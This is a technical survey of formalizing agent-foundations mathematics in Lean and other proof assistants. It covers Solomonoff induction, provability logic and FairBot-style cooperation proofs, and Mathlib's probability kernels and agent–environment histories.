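One way to define Solomonoff induction's prior, M, is to feed coin flips to a universal machine that prints its output bit by bit and can't erase anything. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Shorter programs are more likely to come up, so sequences with short programs get more weight. After observing x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

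A toy machine with three programs shows what is unusual about M:

| Coin flips | Output | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000… | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1111… | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1, then nothing more | 1/4 |

For this machine M(1) = 1/2, while M(10) = 0 and M(11) = 1/4. The difference of 1/4 comes from the program that prints a single 1 and then runs forever without printing anything else. In general M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x), and a function M that satisfies this inequality and M(empty string) ≤ 1 is called a semimeasure.

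Leaving out programs that get stuck would avoid the missing weight, but no algorithm can identify all of them, because that would solve the halting problem. With these programs included, M is lower semicomputable, which means a program can calculate better and better lower bounds for M(x) by running more programs for longer, but can't in general determine how close they are to M(x).

### The prediction theorem

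Suppose the bits come from a computable probability measure μ, which the universal machine can simulate after reading a k-bit header. Then M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ μ(x) for every string x. This is enough to show that M learns to predict the sequence:

1. Taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ k ln 2, however long x is.
2. Both μ(x) and M(x) are products of one-step predictions (apart from the starting value of M, which is at most 1). The logarithm is therefore at least the sum of one term per step. Averaged over sequences from μ, each term is the relative entropy between the two predictions.
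3. This relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities that μ and M give to the next bit being 1.

The expected squared differences therefore add up to at most (k ln 2)/2 over the infinite sequence. For k = 12 the bound is about 4.16, so the expected squared difference can be 0.01 or more on at most 415 steps. The first inequality also implies that no computable predictor can beat M's total logarithmic score by more than a constant. The forum post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* makes this point informally.

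The documentation of Milovanov's library lists Solomonoff induction among the formalized results but does not give the exact theorem. It gives more detail about a related predictor that uses one hypothesis at a time rather than a mixture. Given data x, this predictor chooses the computable measure Q with the smallest value of 3·K(Q) − log₂ Q(x). A hypothesis with complexity 20 is therefore preferred to one with complexity 10 only if it makes the data more than 2³⁰ times as likely.

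The library includes a proof that this predictor's forecasts converge to those of any computable source on every sequence that is random for that source. The sum of its squared errors is finite both on each such sequence and in expectation.

### Why a semimeasure is not a probability measure

In Mathlib, a probability measure on infinite binary sequences has to be additive. Every sequence that starts with 1 starts with either 10 or 11, so the probabilities of those two prefixes must add up to the probability of starting with 1. In the toy example they add up to 1/4 instead of 1/2. No probability measure has these values, so M can't be an element of Mathlib's type `ProbabilityMeasure`.

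In June, Milovanov's library stated many of its semimeasure results with Mathlib's extended nonnegative real numbers, which run from 0 to infinity. These are enough for inequalities such as M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ μ(x), and for the prediction theorem, because it averages over the true measure μ. But an agent that maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs has to average over M, which is only a semimeasure, and Mathlib's integrals require a measure.

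One solution is to count finite outputs as possible outcomes. In the toy example, the probabilities are then 1/2 for 0000…, 1/4 for 1111… and 1/4 for the finite string 1, which add up to 1. In Lean, this requires a space of finite and infinite sequences and a theorem that extends any semimeasure to a measure on that space. A project at the Australian National University, *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Approximations of Lower Semi-Computable Semi-Measures* (2026), is investigating such an extension theorem on paper.

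Another solution is to rescale M so that the weights of x0 and x1 add up to the weight of x. This gives an ordinary probability measure, but it changes the predictions, and the measure is no longer lower semicomputable in general. In the toy example, rescaling raises the probability that a 1 follows the first 1 from 1/2 to 1.

The right solution depends on what the missing weight means. It could mean that the observations stop, or that the agent has no opinion about what comes next. The work behind *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* began with a small technical difference between two definitions of an agent's expected reward. A formalization would have to choose one of these definitions or include both.

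### Earlier work in HOL4 and Coq

Other proof assistants have older work on this subject. *Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* (2008) includes an Isabelle proof of the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, a converse of Kraft's inequality. If a program lists strings with desired description lengths, and the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, then some prefix machine has a description of the desired length for each listed string.

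In *On the Formalisation of Kolmogorov Complexity*, Catt and Norrish (2021) used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove the invariance theorem, the uncomputability of complexity, Kraft's inequality and several inequalities between complexities. Milovanov's February version contained similar results, but not Kraft's inequality. Catt and Norrish wanted to support proofs about intelligent agents. Catt included the work in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis about AIXI, an uncomputable agent that uses a prior like Solomonoff's to choose actions.

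*A Formalization of Kolmogorov Complexity in Synthetic Computability Theory* (Lauermann, 2021) takes a different approach in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Coq's logic is constructive, so one can treat every function on the natural numbers as computable and avoid building programs by hand. Mathlib can't use this shortcut because its logic is classical. Lauermann proved the invariance theorem, the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity, and a lower bound on the number of random numbers of each length. He also showed that a program can list all compressible numbers, but no program can list an infinite set of only random numbers. *Exploring randomness computably* (Trucchi, Kirst and Forster) presents plans for further work on complexity in Rocq.

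### No formal definition of AIXI

Solomonoff induction only predicts, whereas AIXI's actions can affect what it observes and how much reward it gets (*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011)). *AIXI Agent foundations* aims to make the theory of AIXI a central paradigm for the field. However, no formal definition of AIXI seems to exist in Lean or any other proof assistant. Milovanov's library has no class of interactive environments over which an agent could have a simplicity prior.

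The conditional complexity in Milovanov's library does not fill this gap. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given another string y, and the program can read all of y from the start. An environment, however, receives the agent's actions one at a time. If y were the full list of actions, an environment could give a reward at step 1 that depends on the action at step 5.

A correct definition has to require that the weight of the first t observations depends only on the first t actions. Someone would then have to prove that a universal environment exists, meaning one that gives every sequence of observations at least a constant fraction of the weight that any other environment in the class gives it. The proof can probably follow the one for semimeasures closely, with the actions as an extra input.

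## Provability logic and programs that reason about proofs

The program from the recursion theorem cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but programs that search for proofs about each other can cooperate even if their code differs. Stating theorems about such programs requires a formal theory that can express claims about its own proofs. Foundation, a Lean library that builds on Mathlib, provides this. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) describes the library.

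### Provability as a formula of arithmetic

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. Its formulas are only about numbers, but numbering formulas and proofs, as Mathlib numbers programs, turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. The provability predicate Pr(x) is an arithmetical formula that is true if some number encodes a proof in PA of the formula with number x. For a sentence A, □A abbreviates Pr applied to A's number and is read as "A is provable".

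Most of the theory needs only three facts about □, called the derivability conditions:

- D1: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- D2: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: PA proves □A → □□A.

The list does not include □A → A. This is true for every A, provided PA proves only true sentences, but PA can't prove it for every A. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □A → A, then PA already proves A. The proof starts by using the diagonal lemma, the counterpart of the recursion theorem for formulas, to get a self-referential sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → A).

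1. PA proves ψ → (□ψ → A). By D1 and two uses of D2, it also proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □A).
2. By D3, PA proves □ψ → □□ψ, so it proves □ψ → □A.
3. With the assumption □A → A, this gives □ψ → A. That is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so PA proves ψ.
4. By D1, PA proves □ψ, and step 3 then gives A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is a contradiction, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ expresses that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥. Löb's theorem also restricts agents that reason in PA. They can prove "if PA proves A, then A is true" only for claims A that they can already prove.

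### GL and Solovay's theorem

GL, or Gödel–Löb logic, treats □ as a symbol with its own rules and leaves out the arithmetic. Its formulas contain propositional variables, the usual connectives and □. The axioms are the propositional tautologies and all formulas of the forms

□(A → B) → (□A → □B) and □(□A → A) → □A.

The two rules let one infer B from A and A → B, and □A from A. Many presentations, including the one in Foundation, add □A → □□A as an axiom, although it follows from the others.

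To translate a modal formula into arithmetic, one chooses an arithmetical sentence for each variable and replaces □ with the provability predicate. Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves all its translations. In Foundation the theorem is one line:

```
theorem LogicGL.eq_provabilityLogic_peano_arithmetic :
  @LogicGL α = PA.provabilityLogic
```

The left side is the set of formulas that GL proves. The right side is the set of formulas whose translations PA always proves.

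The easy half of Solovay's theorem follows from the derivability conditions and a version of Löb's theorem proved inside arithmetic. The hard half uses finite models. A model for GL has finitely many worlds with arrows between them. No arrow leads from a world to itself, and if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, there is also one from u to w. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world its arrows lead to. For example, □p → p fails at a world where p is false and no arrows lead out, because □p is true at any world with no outgoing arrows.

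GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such model. If GL doesn't prove A, then A is false at some world of a finite model. Solovay constructs an arithmetical sentence for each world of that model, so that what PA can prove about these sentences reflects the model's arrows. The sentences give a translation of A that PA doesn't prove.

Solovay's second theorem shows that the formulas whose translations are all true form a logic, S, that is stronger than GL. S adds □A → A to GL but drops the rule that infers □A from A. For example, S proves ¬□⊥, which expresses PA's consistency, but GL does not.

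### The Foundation library

Saitou and Noguchi completed machine-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems in September 2024 and of Solovay's theorem in April 2025. They know of no earlier machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem, and no earlier one of the incompleteness theorems that works entirely within arithmetic. Paulson's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2013), in the proof assistant Isabelle, was the first machine-assisted proof of the second incompleteness theorem, but it uses a theory of finite sets, in which formulas are easier to encode.

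The main difficulty is that the second theorem requires proofs about proofs inside arithmetic. A direct approach would involve a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean. Saitou and Noguchi instead show that a statement holds in every model of the arithmetical theory, then apply the completeness theorem, which guarantees that a formal proof exists. According to the documentation of Formalized Formal Logic, the project behind Foundation, they can use ordinary mathematical arguments inside a model, including definitions and proofs from Mathlib. Numbers encode finite sets through their binary digits, so 13, which is 1101 in binary, encodes the set {0, 2, 3}. Formulas and proofs are then built from such sets.

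The theorems hold for many theories besides PA. A Σ₁ sentence, such as "this program halts", asserts that a number with some checkable property exists. A theory is Σ₁-sound if it proves no false Σ₁ sentence. IΣ₁ is PA with induction only for Σ₁ formulas, and R₀ is a much weaker theory without induction, whose axioms are basic facts about particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5.

| Result in Foundation | The theory must contain | Further condition |
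|---|---|---|
| First incompleteness theorem | R₀ | Σ₁-sound |
| Gödel–Rosser incompleteness theorem | IΣ₁ | consistent |
| Second incompleteness theorem | IΣ₁ | consistent |
| Löb's theorem | IΣ₁ | none |
| Solovay's first theorem (GL) | IΣ₁ | Σ₁-sound |
| Solovay's second theorem (S) | IΣ₁ | all theorems true |

Each result also requires the set of axioms to be definable in arithmetic in a suitably simple way. Foundation includes proofs that PA and IΣ₁ meet this requirement and are Σ₁-sound. Applying Chaitin-style incompleteness to PA would probably need the same facts.

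Foundation also has Tarski's theorem that no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth, and Church's theorem that no program can decide which sentences a Σ₁-sound theory containing R₀ proves. The statement of Church's theorem uses Mathlib's definition of a computable predicate, so Foundation is already connected to Mathlib's computability files.

A program may search for proofs in one theory T while an observer reasons about it in another theory U. The classification theorem, also in Foundation, lists every modal logic that can arise as the set of principles about provability in T that U proves. If U consists of all true sentences, there are four cases. The logic is S if T proves only true sentences, and a weaker logic called D if T is Σ₁-sound but proves a false sentence. The other two cases cover theories T that are not Σ₁-sound.

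One such theory is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem, but it proves its own inconsistency. It therefore proves that a program searching its theorems for a contradiction will eventually find one, although the program runs forever. An agent that trusted this theory would make false predictions about programs, and GL alone would not describe its reasoning. Foundation's general version of Solovay's theorem gives the right logic, which is GL with the axiom □⊥.

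The library covers two more logics with arithmetical readings. Grz describes □ when it means "provable and true", and GL.3 describes provability when the variables stand only for sentences built from consistency statements. The proofs of two facts about provability logic still contain `sorry`, but the classification theorem doesn't depend on them. A larger gap is that Foundation's incompleteness theorems do not yet apply to the standard set theory, ZFC. Foundation has the ZFC axioms, but nobody has formalized the translation of arithmetic into set theory. Agents that reason in ZFC are therefore outside Foundation's scope for now.

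Saitou and Noguchi's experience with AI suggests where human effort is still necessary. They first completed the three main theorems without AI-generated code. Later, a human author chose the strategy and wrote the formal statements, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the proofs. Most of the classification theorem and a general reorganization of the code took about three weeks this way. In a separate experiment, AI formalized the theorem that PA can't prove that Goodstein sequences terminate. The code contains no `sorry` and no extra axioms, but they do not count it among their results, because a person is still checking its definitions and statements.

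### Automatic proofs in HOL Light

Earlier work on GL used the proof assistant HOL Light. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (Perini Brogi, 2021) gives a formal proof that GL proves exactly the formulas true in all finite models of the kind above. The proof required about 120 lemmas derived within GL, many of which textbooks leave to the reader.

The finite models make GL decidable, since it is enough to check models with at most 2ⁿ worlds for a formula of size n. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022), in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, first gave the question about models to HOL Light's general-purpose automation, which failed even on □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, an instance of one of GL's axioms. They then wrote a specialized procedure that tries to build a countermodel step by step. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the procedure produces a HOL Light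 theorem. Otherwise it gives the user the information needed to build a countermodel. The procedure proved 56 test lemmas in about 3.5 seconds. Bilotta (2025), in *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems*, extends the completeness proofs to three other modal logics.

The HOL Light project has automated proof search for GL, but its □ is only a symbol, and no theorem connects it to proofs in PA. Foundation, the Lean project, has that connection but no automation for GL. It formalizes the same kind of proof search and includes a Lean proof that the search terminates, but users can't run it as a tactic. For the HOL Light search, termination is proved only on paper. Because GL is decidable, a GL tactic for Lean would spare both people and automated provers a lot of routine work.

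### Two programs that each look for a proof

Suppose two programs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each can read the other's source code. Each cooperates if it can prove in PA that the other cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such a program FairBot. Let A be the sentence "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and B the sentence "program 2 cooperates with program 1". From the programs' definitions, PA proves

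A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

Two outcomes look possible. Either each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, or neither finds one and both defect. Löb's theorem rules out the second outcome:

1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B, so it proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
2. If A ∧ B is provable, then so are A and B separately. PA therefore proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
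4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both programs find their proofs and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The derivation uses only one direction of each equivalence. The other direction, A → □B for program 1, protects that program from exploitation. Program 1 cooperates only if PA proves B, and if PA proves only truths, B is then true.

The programs don't need the same source code, and they can search for proofs in different formal systems if those systems have a suitable common core. However, FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although FairBot would earn more by defecting.

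PrudentBot fixes this. It cooperates with X if both PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. A single □ operator is still enough, because PA+1 proves a sentence C exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → C.

Finite models turn the question of what these programs do into a short calculation. Call the length of the longest chain of arrows from a world its rank. Then □⊥ is true only at rank 0, and □□⊥ only at ranks 0 and 1. In each match, the first program's cooperation is equivalent to a formula without variables:

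| Match | Formula | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above | First program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | ⊤ (always true) | true | true | true | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | true | false | false | defects |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | true | true | false | defects |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | ⊤ | true | true | true | cooperates |

The program's actual choice is the value that the formula keeps at all high ranks. Foundation includes the theory behind this method, including a theorem that GL and GL.3 prove the same variable-free formulas. It is therefore enough to check models whose worlds form a single chain.

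### From sentences to programs

Foundation already has what the derivation about A and B needs, namely Löb's theorem and a version of the diagonal lemma for several sentences at once. For two sentences, the lemma gives A and B such that PA proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. The four steps above should then take only a few lines of Lean.

Moving from sentences to programs takes more work. Program 1 could be a Mathlib `Code` that searches for a proof of B, and program 2 one that searches for a proof of A. PA proves both sentences, so both searches succeed. A is true exactly when program 1 finds a proof of B, so A can correctly be read as "program 1 cooperates". A theorem about two program codes is therefore feasible. But these programs have their target sentences built in, whereas a real FairBot has to read an arbitrary opponent's code and construct the sentence itself.

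This requires a formula Out(c, n) in PA meaning "program c outputs 1 on input n". Foundation's representation theorem provides one for which PA proves every true sentence Out(c, n) and no false one. But the argument also requires PA to prove □Out(c₂, c₁) → Out(c₁, c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the codes of two FairBots. PA must therefore prove that the search program c₁ succeeds if the proof it is looking for exists, without assuming that one does. The representation theorem doesn't give this. Someone would have to define Mathlib's evaluator inside arithmetic, show that PA proves the expected equations for it, and then verify the search program in PA. This is probably the largest gap, though filling it requires no new mathematics.

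Real programs also have to stop searching. A FairBot with no limit on its search runs forever against DefectBot, so running forever has to count as defection. Barasz and colleagues also describe a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a fixed length, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for such agents. The usual proof of Löb's theorem does not carry over directly, because combining a proof of A → B with a proof of A gives a longer proof of B. D2 therefore fails if □ means "has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols", and each step has to keep track of proof lengths.

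Foundation doesn't list a bounded Löb's theorem among its results. It does have a predicate for proofs whose Gödel number is below a given bound, and a sentence stating that it has no such proof. The sentence is true and provable, but the Gödel numbers of all its proofs exceed the bound, so an agent that stops searching at the bound never finds one.

### Defining modal agents

To prove theorems about all programs like FairBot and PrudentBot, Barasz and colleagues define modal agents. They treat an agent X as an arithmetical formula with one free variable, and X(Z) is the sentence that results from inserting the number of Z's formula. X is a modal agent if there are finitely many simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ and a modal formula φ such that, for every agent Z, PA proves

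X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Every variable in φ must be inside a □, so X's action depends only on what PA can prove about Z. FairBot's formula φ(p) is □p, and its definition doesn't refer to any simpler agents. PrudentBot's definition refers to one, DefectBot.

Neither Saitou and Noguchi's paper nor the list of results in Reservoir's *Foundation* includes modal agents. Their definition should be short, because *Foundation* already has a type for arithmetical formulas with one free variable and a function that translates modal formulas into arithmetic.

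The central theorem about modal agents is that their modal formulas alone determine how they act towards each other. Its proof depends on the modal fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, if p occurs in φ(p) only inside boxes, there is a formula D without p such that GL proves D ↔ φ(D). For two FairBots, A ↔ □□A, and the fixed point is ⊤. Foundation has the fixed-point theorem and a proof that any other modal formula with the same property is equivalent to D.

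Barasz and colleagues need a stronger form of uniqueness. X(Z) is an arithmetical sentence and need not be the translation of any modal formula, so the theorem has to cover arithmetical sentences too. They get this from a formula provable in GL, which states that if p and q both satisfy the fixed-point equation, at the current world and every later one, then p and q are equivalent. Saitou and Noguchi's paper doesn't state this version, but it follows by induction on rank, because at each world φ(p) depends only on p's values at later worlds, where p and q agree by the induction hypothesis. Foundation's completeness theorem then gives a proof of the formula in GL, and the easy direction of Solovay's theorem carries it over to PA.

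With these additions, a prover could attempt a result whose proof Barasz and colleagues only outline in a footnote because it had grown too long. They describe a sequence of increasingly cautious variants of FairBot and claim that, for any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, there is a point in the sequence after which the agent reaches mutual cooperation with none of the variants.

The first open problem on their list asks instead whether there is a natural and useful definition of an optimal modal agent. Several obvious candidates fail because, for any two modal agents that ever act differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. A prover can test a proposed definition, but until someone proposes one, there is no statement to put into Lean.

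## Probability measures, Markov kernels and stochastic processes

FairBot and PrudentBot act once, in a game with no randomness. A theory of an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain environment needs a probability distribution over everything that could happen, however long the agent runs. Mathlib can build this distribution from rules for how the agent acts and how the environment responds.

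### Measures and kernels

A random quantity with countably many possible values can be described by the probability of each value. This doesn't work for a uniformly random real number between 0 and 1, because every value has probability 0. Measure theory therefore assigns probabilities to sets of values. A measurable space is a set with a chosen collection of subsets, called the measurable sets. The collection contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any countable number of them. A probability measure assigns each measurable set a number from 0 to 1. The whole space has probability 1, and the probability of a union of countably many disjoint measurable sets is the sum of their probabilities.

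A Markov kernel from X to Y assigns a probability measure on Y to each point of X. For every measurable set B in Y, the probability of B must be a measurable function of the point. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) gives the weather as an example of a kernel from {good, bad} to itself. The next day is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad day.

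Mathlib has two main ways to run one kernel after another. The composition-product keeps the intermediate result. If today is good, it gives these probabilities for the next two days:

| Tomorrow | Day after | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64 |
| good | bad | 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16 |
| bad | good | 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.08 |
| bad | bad | 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12 |

Composition keeps only the last day, so it gives good weather a probability of 0.64 + 0.08 = 0.72.

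Measurable functions and measures are both special cases of kernels. A measurable function f is a kernel that, at each x, gives f(x) probability 1, and a measure is a kernel from a space with one point. A theorem about agents with random policies therefore also covers agents with deterministic policies.

Default values are a risk here as well. If a function X is not measurable, Mathlib sets its distribution to the zero measure, and Lean raises no error. A theorem about a random variable therefore has to state the measurability assumption that written mathematics takes for granted.

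### Conditioning on events of probability zero

The probability of z given y is usually P(y, z)/P(y), but this is 0/0 if y is a real number drawn from a continuous distribution. The disintegration theorem avoids this division. In its simplest form, it gives, for any probability measure on pairs (y, z), a kernel η from Y to Z such that drawing y from its marginal distribution and then z from η(y) reproduces the original measure. This kernel is the conditional distribution of z given y.

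The theorem assumes that Z is a standard Borel space, meaning that its measurable sets are generated by the open sets of some complete metric with a countable dense subset. Countable sets, the real numbers and spaces of infinite sequences of either qualify. Mathlib's version allows the measure on pairs to depend on a further variable x in X, but then also requires that X is countable or that countably many sets generate the measurable sets of Y.

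The proof approximates conditioning on a point by conditioning on small regions:

1. Divide Y into finitely many cells. For a cell with positive probability, the ordinary ratio gives the probability that z ≤ q given that y is in the cell.
2. Divide the cells into smaller ones, again and again. The ratios form a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value, and a theorem in Mathlib shows that they converge except on a set of y with probability 0.
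3. Do this for every rational number q. There are only countably many, so the exceptional sets together still have probability 0. The limits give a cumulative distribution function for z at almost every y.

This covers the case where Z is the real line. Every standard Borel space is equivalent to a measurable subset of the line, so the general case follows.

The conditional distribution is unique only up to a set of y with probability 0. If an agent always moves left, for example, any distribution is a valid conditional distribution of its observation given that it moves right. Lean's `condDistrib` still returns one, but that distribution carries no information about the environment. A conjecture about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently must therefore refer to the environment's kernel, because conditioning on the agent's behaviour can't recover it.

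### Posteriors, independence and relative entropy

A prior over hypotheses and a kernel giving the distribution of the data under each hypothesis together define a measure on pairs of hypothesis and data. Mathlib defines the posterior by swapping the two coordinates and disintegrating, which gives a kernel from data to hypotheses. In the weather example, if today is equally likely to be good or bad and tomorrow turns out good, the probability that today was good is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3. Degenne proves that the posterior satisfies Bayes' theorem whenever each hypothesis's data distribution has a density with respect to the overall distribution of the data, which is always the case when the set of hypotheses is countable.

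Kernels also let Mathlib treat independence and conditional independence as one concept. Two random variables are independent with respect to a kernel κ if, for almost every t, the probability under κ(t) that both land in given sets is the product of the separate probabilities. A constant kernel gives ordinary independence, and the kernel of conditional probabilities gives conditional independence, so each lemma needs a full proof only for kernels. The drawback is that Mathlib defines conditional independence only on standard Borel spaces, although the textbook definition makes sense on any probability space.

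Degenne defined sub-Gaussian variables, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, in the same way. His original definition was too weak to prove that the sum of two such variables, one generated after the other, is sub-Gaussian, so he strengthened one of the conditions. The original definition had compiled without errors, and the problem appeared only when he tried to use it in a proof.

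Kullback–Leibler divergence is the relative entropy that appears in the proof of Solomonoff's prediction theorem. For probability measures μ and ν it is the average under μ of the logarithm of the density of μ with respect to ν, or infinity if no such density exists. Its chain rule splits the divergence between two joint distributions into one term for the first step and one for the second:

KL(μ ⊗ κ, ν ⊗ η) = KL(μ, ν) + KL(μ ⊗ κ, μ ⊗ η).

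Here ⊗ is the composition-product. Applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum in Solomonoff's argument, which has one term per step. Textbooks write the last term as an average of KL(κ(x), η(x)) over x, which requires proving that this quantity is measurable in x. Degenne's form requires no assumption about the spaces.

The definition of Kullback–Leibler divergence is in Mathlib, but when Degenne wrote, contributors had moved only a few of its properties there. The chain rule and the data-processing inequality (passing two distributions through the same kernel never increases their divergence) were in a downstream project. Entropy was in another downstream project, and only for finite sets.

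### The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem

Long-run claims about agents, such as "with probability 1 the agent eventually stops exploring", are about infinite histories. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem provides the probability measure they need. It starts with a sequence of measurable spaces X₀, X₁, X₂, … and, for each n, a Markov kernel κₙ from X₀ × … × Xₙ to Xₙ₊₁, which gives the distribution of the next value after any history up to time n. From these it constructs the only Markov kernel from X₀ to infinite sequences that agrees with the κₙ on every finite stretch of time. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes the Lean proof. The last of the code entered Mathlib in March 2025 (Marion, 2025, *Formalization paper on probability theory*).

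Repeated composition-products give the probability of any event that depends on finitely many steps. To extend these probabilities to all measurable events, it is enough to show that if events A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … each depend on finitely many steps and have no infinite sequence in common, their probabilities tend to 0. Suppose instead that all the probabilities are at least some ε > 0.

1. The probability of Aₙ is an average, over the possible values x₁ of the first step, of the probability of Aₙ given x₁.
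2. These conditional probabilities decrease as n grows, and their limit has an average of at least ε. So for some x₁ the limit is at least ε, and the probability of every Aₙ given x₁ is then at least ε.
3. The same argument gives a suitable x₂, then x₃, and so on.
4. Each Aₙ depends on finitely many steps. Once the chosen values cover those steps, the conditional probability of Aₙ is either 0 or 1. It is at least ε, so it is 1, and the sequence x₁, x₂, … lies in every Aₙ. This contradicts the assumption that the events have no sequence in common.

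The proof of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem uses no topology, because the kernels supply the conditional probabilities for choosing each value. An agent's observations can therefore come from any measurable space. Kolmogorov's extension theorem also builds a measure on infinite histories, but from the joint distributions of finitely many steps. Its proof has no kernels to use in choosing values, so it relies on compact sets, which requires assumptions about the spaces.

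The hard part of the formalization was handling Lean's types, not the mathematical idea. On paper X × Y × Z is one space, but in Lean (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are different types, so even the statement that composition-products are associative fails to compile without explicit conversions. Marion avoided most of these conversions by defining `partialTraj` as a kernel that takes the history up to time a and returns the whole history up to time b, rather than only the values at times a + 1 to b. Two such kernels compose directly, so the fact that going from a to b and then from b to c is the same as going from a to c can be stated in Lean using ordinary composition.

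The textbook proof also cuts events into sections, which are sets of sequences that start at time 1, then at time 2, and so on, each with its own type. Marion replaced sections with integrals of functions on complete sequences. He also needed a way around the seemingly obvious claim that a history continued from x almost surely begins with x. This can't be proved with Lean's library for arbitrary measurable spaces, because the set of histories that don't begin with x may not be measurable. He instead proved and used an equality between two joint distributions.

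The resulting kernel is called `traj`. Marion wrote that only other users could show whether its supporting lemmas were convenient. *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization* (2025) has since used `traj` to define the measure that an optimization algorithm generates, and a library of learning algorithms uses the same theorem for agents.

### An agent and its environment

That library began as Degenne and Rauber's *Bandit algorithms in Lean* and is now part of Lean Machine Learning, a project downstream of Mathlib. Its tutorial, Lean Machine Learning's *Defining an Algorithm*, describes an agent (which it calls an algorithm) by a distribution for the first action and a policy kernel for each later one. The environment has a matching structure. With A for the type of actions and O for the type of observations, the main fields are:

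```
policy   : (n : ℕ) → Kernel (Iic n → A × O) A
feedback : (n : ℕ) → Kernel ((Iic n → A × O) × A) O
```

`Iic n` is the set of times from 0 to n, so `Iic n → A × O` is the type of histories up to time n. The policy kernel maps a history to a distribution over the next action. The environment's kernel maps the history and that action to a distribution over the next observation. The composition-product of the two is a kernel from histories to action–observation pairs. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem combines these kernels, one for each n, into a measure on infinite histories.

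Suppose an agent can move left or right, and each observation is 1 for success or 0 for failure. The agent chooses its first action by a fair coin flip. After a success it repeats its action with probability 0.9, and after a failure it always switches. An action succeeds with probability 0.8 if it is the first one or differs from the previous one, and with probability 0.6 if it is a repeat. The probability of the history "left, success, left, failure" is the product of four numbers:

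| Event | Kernel | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moves left | policy | 0.5 |
| The move succeeds | environment | 0.8 |
| The agent moves left again | policy | 0.9 |
| The move fails | environment | 0.4 |

The result is 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.144. The policy contributes 0.45 and the environment 0.32.

This factorization also simplifies learning, because the policy's factor cancels in Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 each to the environment above and to one where every action succeeds with probability 0.5. The second environment contributes 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 for the same history, so the posterior probability of the first is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.25), or about 0.56. In Lean, the map from environments to history measures can be treated as a kernel, to which Mathlib's posterior applies. The map is automatically measurable if the set of environments is countable.

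The types also enforce the timing condition that a definition of AIXI requires, because an environment's kernel at time n cannot depend on later actions. However, the library requires probabilities to sum to 1, so a semimeasure environment fits only with an extra observation that carries the missing probability.

According to its documentation, LeanBandits, the original version of the library, defines the history measure, `trajMeasure`, for arbitrary measurable spaces. It also proves that the conditional distributions of the next action and observation under this measure are the agent's and environment's kernels. These theorems assume standard Borel spaces because Mathlib's conditional distributions do.

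For most theorems, Lean Machine Learning recommends against using this particular measure. Its predicate `IsAlgEnvSeq` applies to any sequences of random actions and observations, on any probability space, that have the right conditional distributions. The library proves that such sequences always exist and that any two have the same joint distribution. A theorem about all such sequences therefore applies even when another project constructed them differently.

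When Degenne wrote, Mathlib still lacked lemmas for deriving properties of a process from properties of its kernels. For example, if each kernel depends only on the latest state, the future should be conditionally independent of the past given that state. Mathlib had a theorem that expresses conditional independence through conditional distributions, so the missing lemmas should not be difficult to prove. Without them, anyone who proves a theorem about agents with limited memory has to derive this independence separately.

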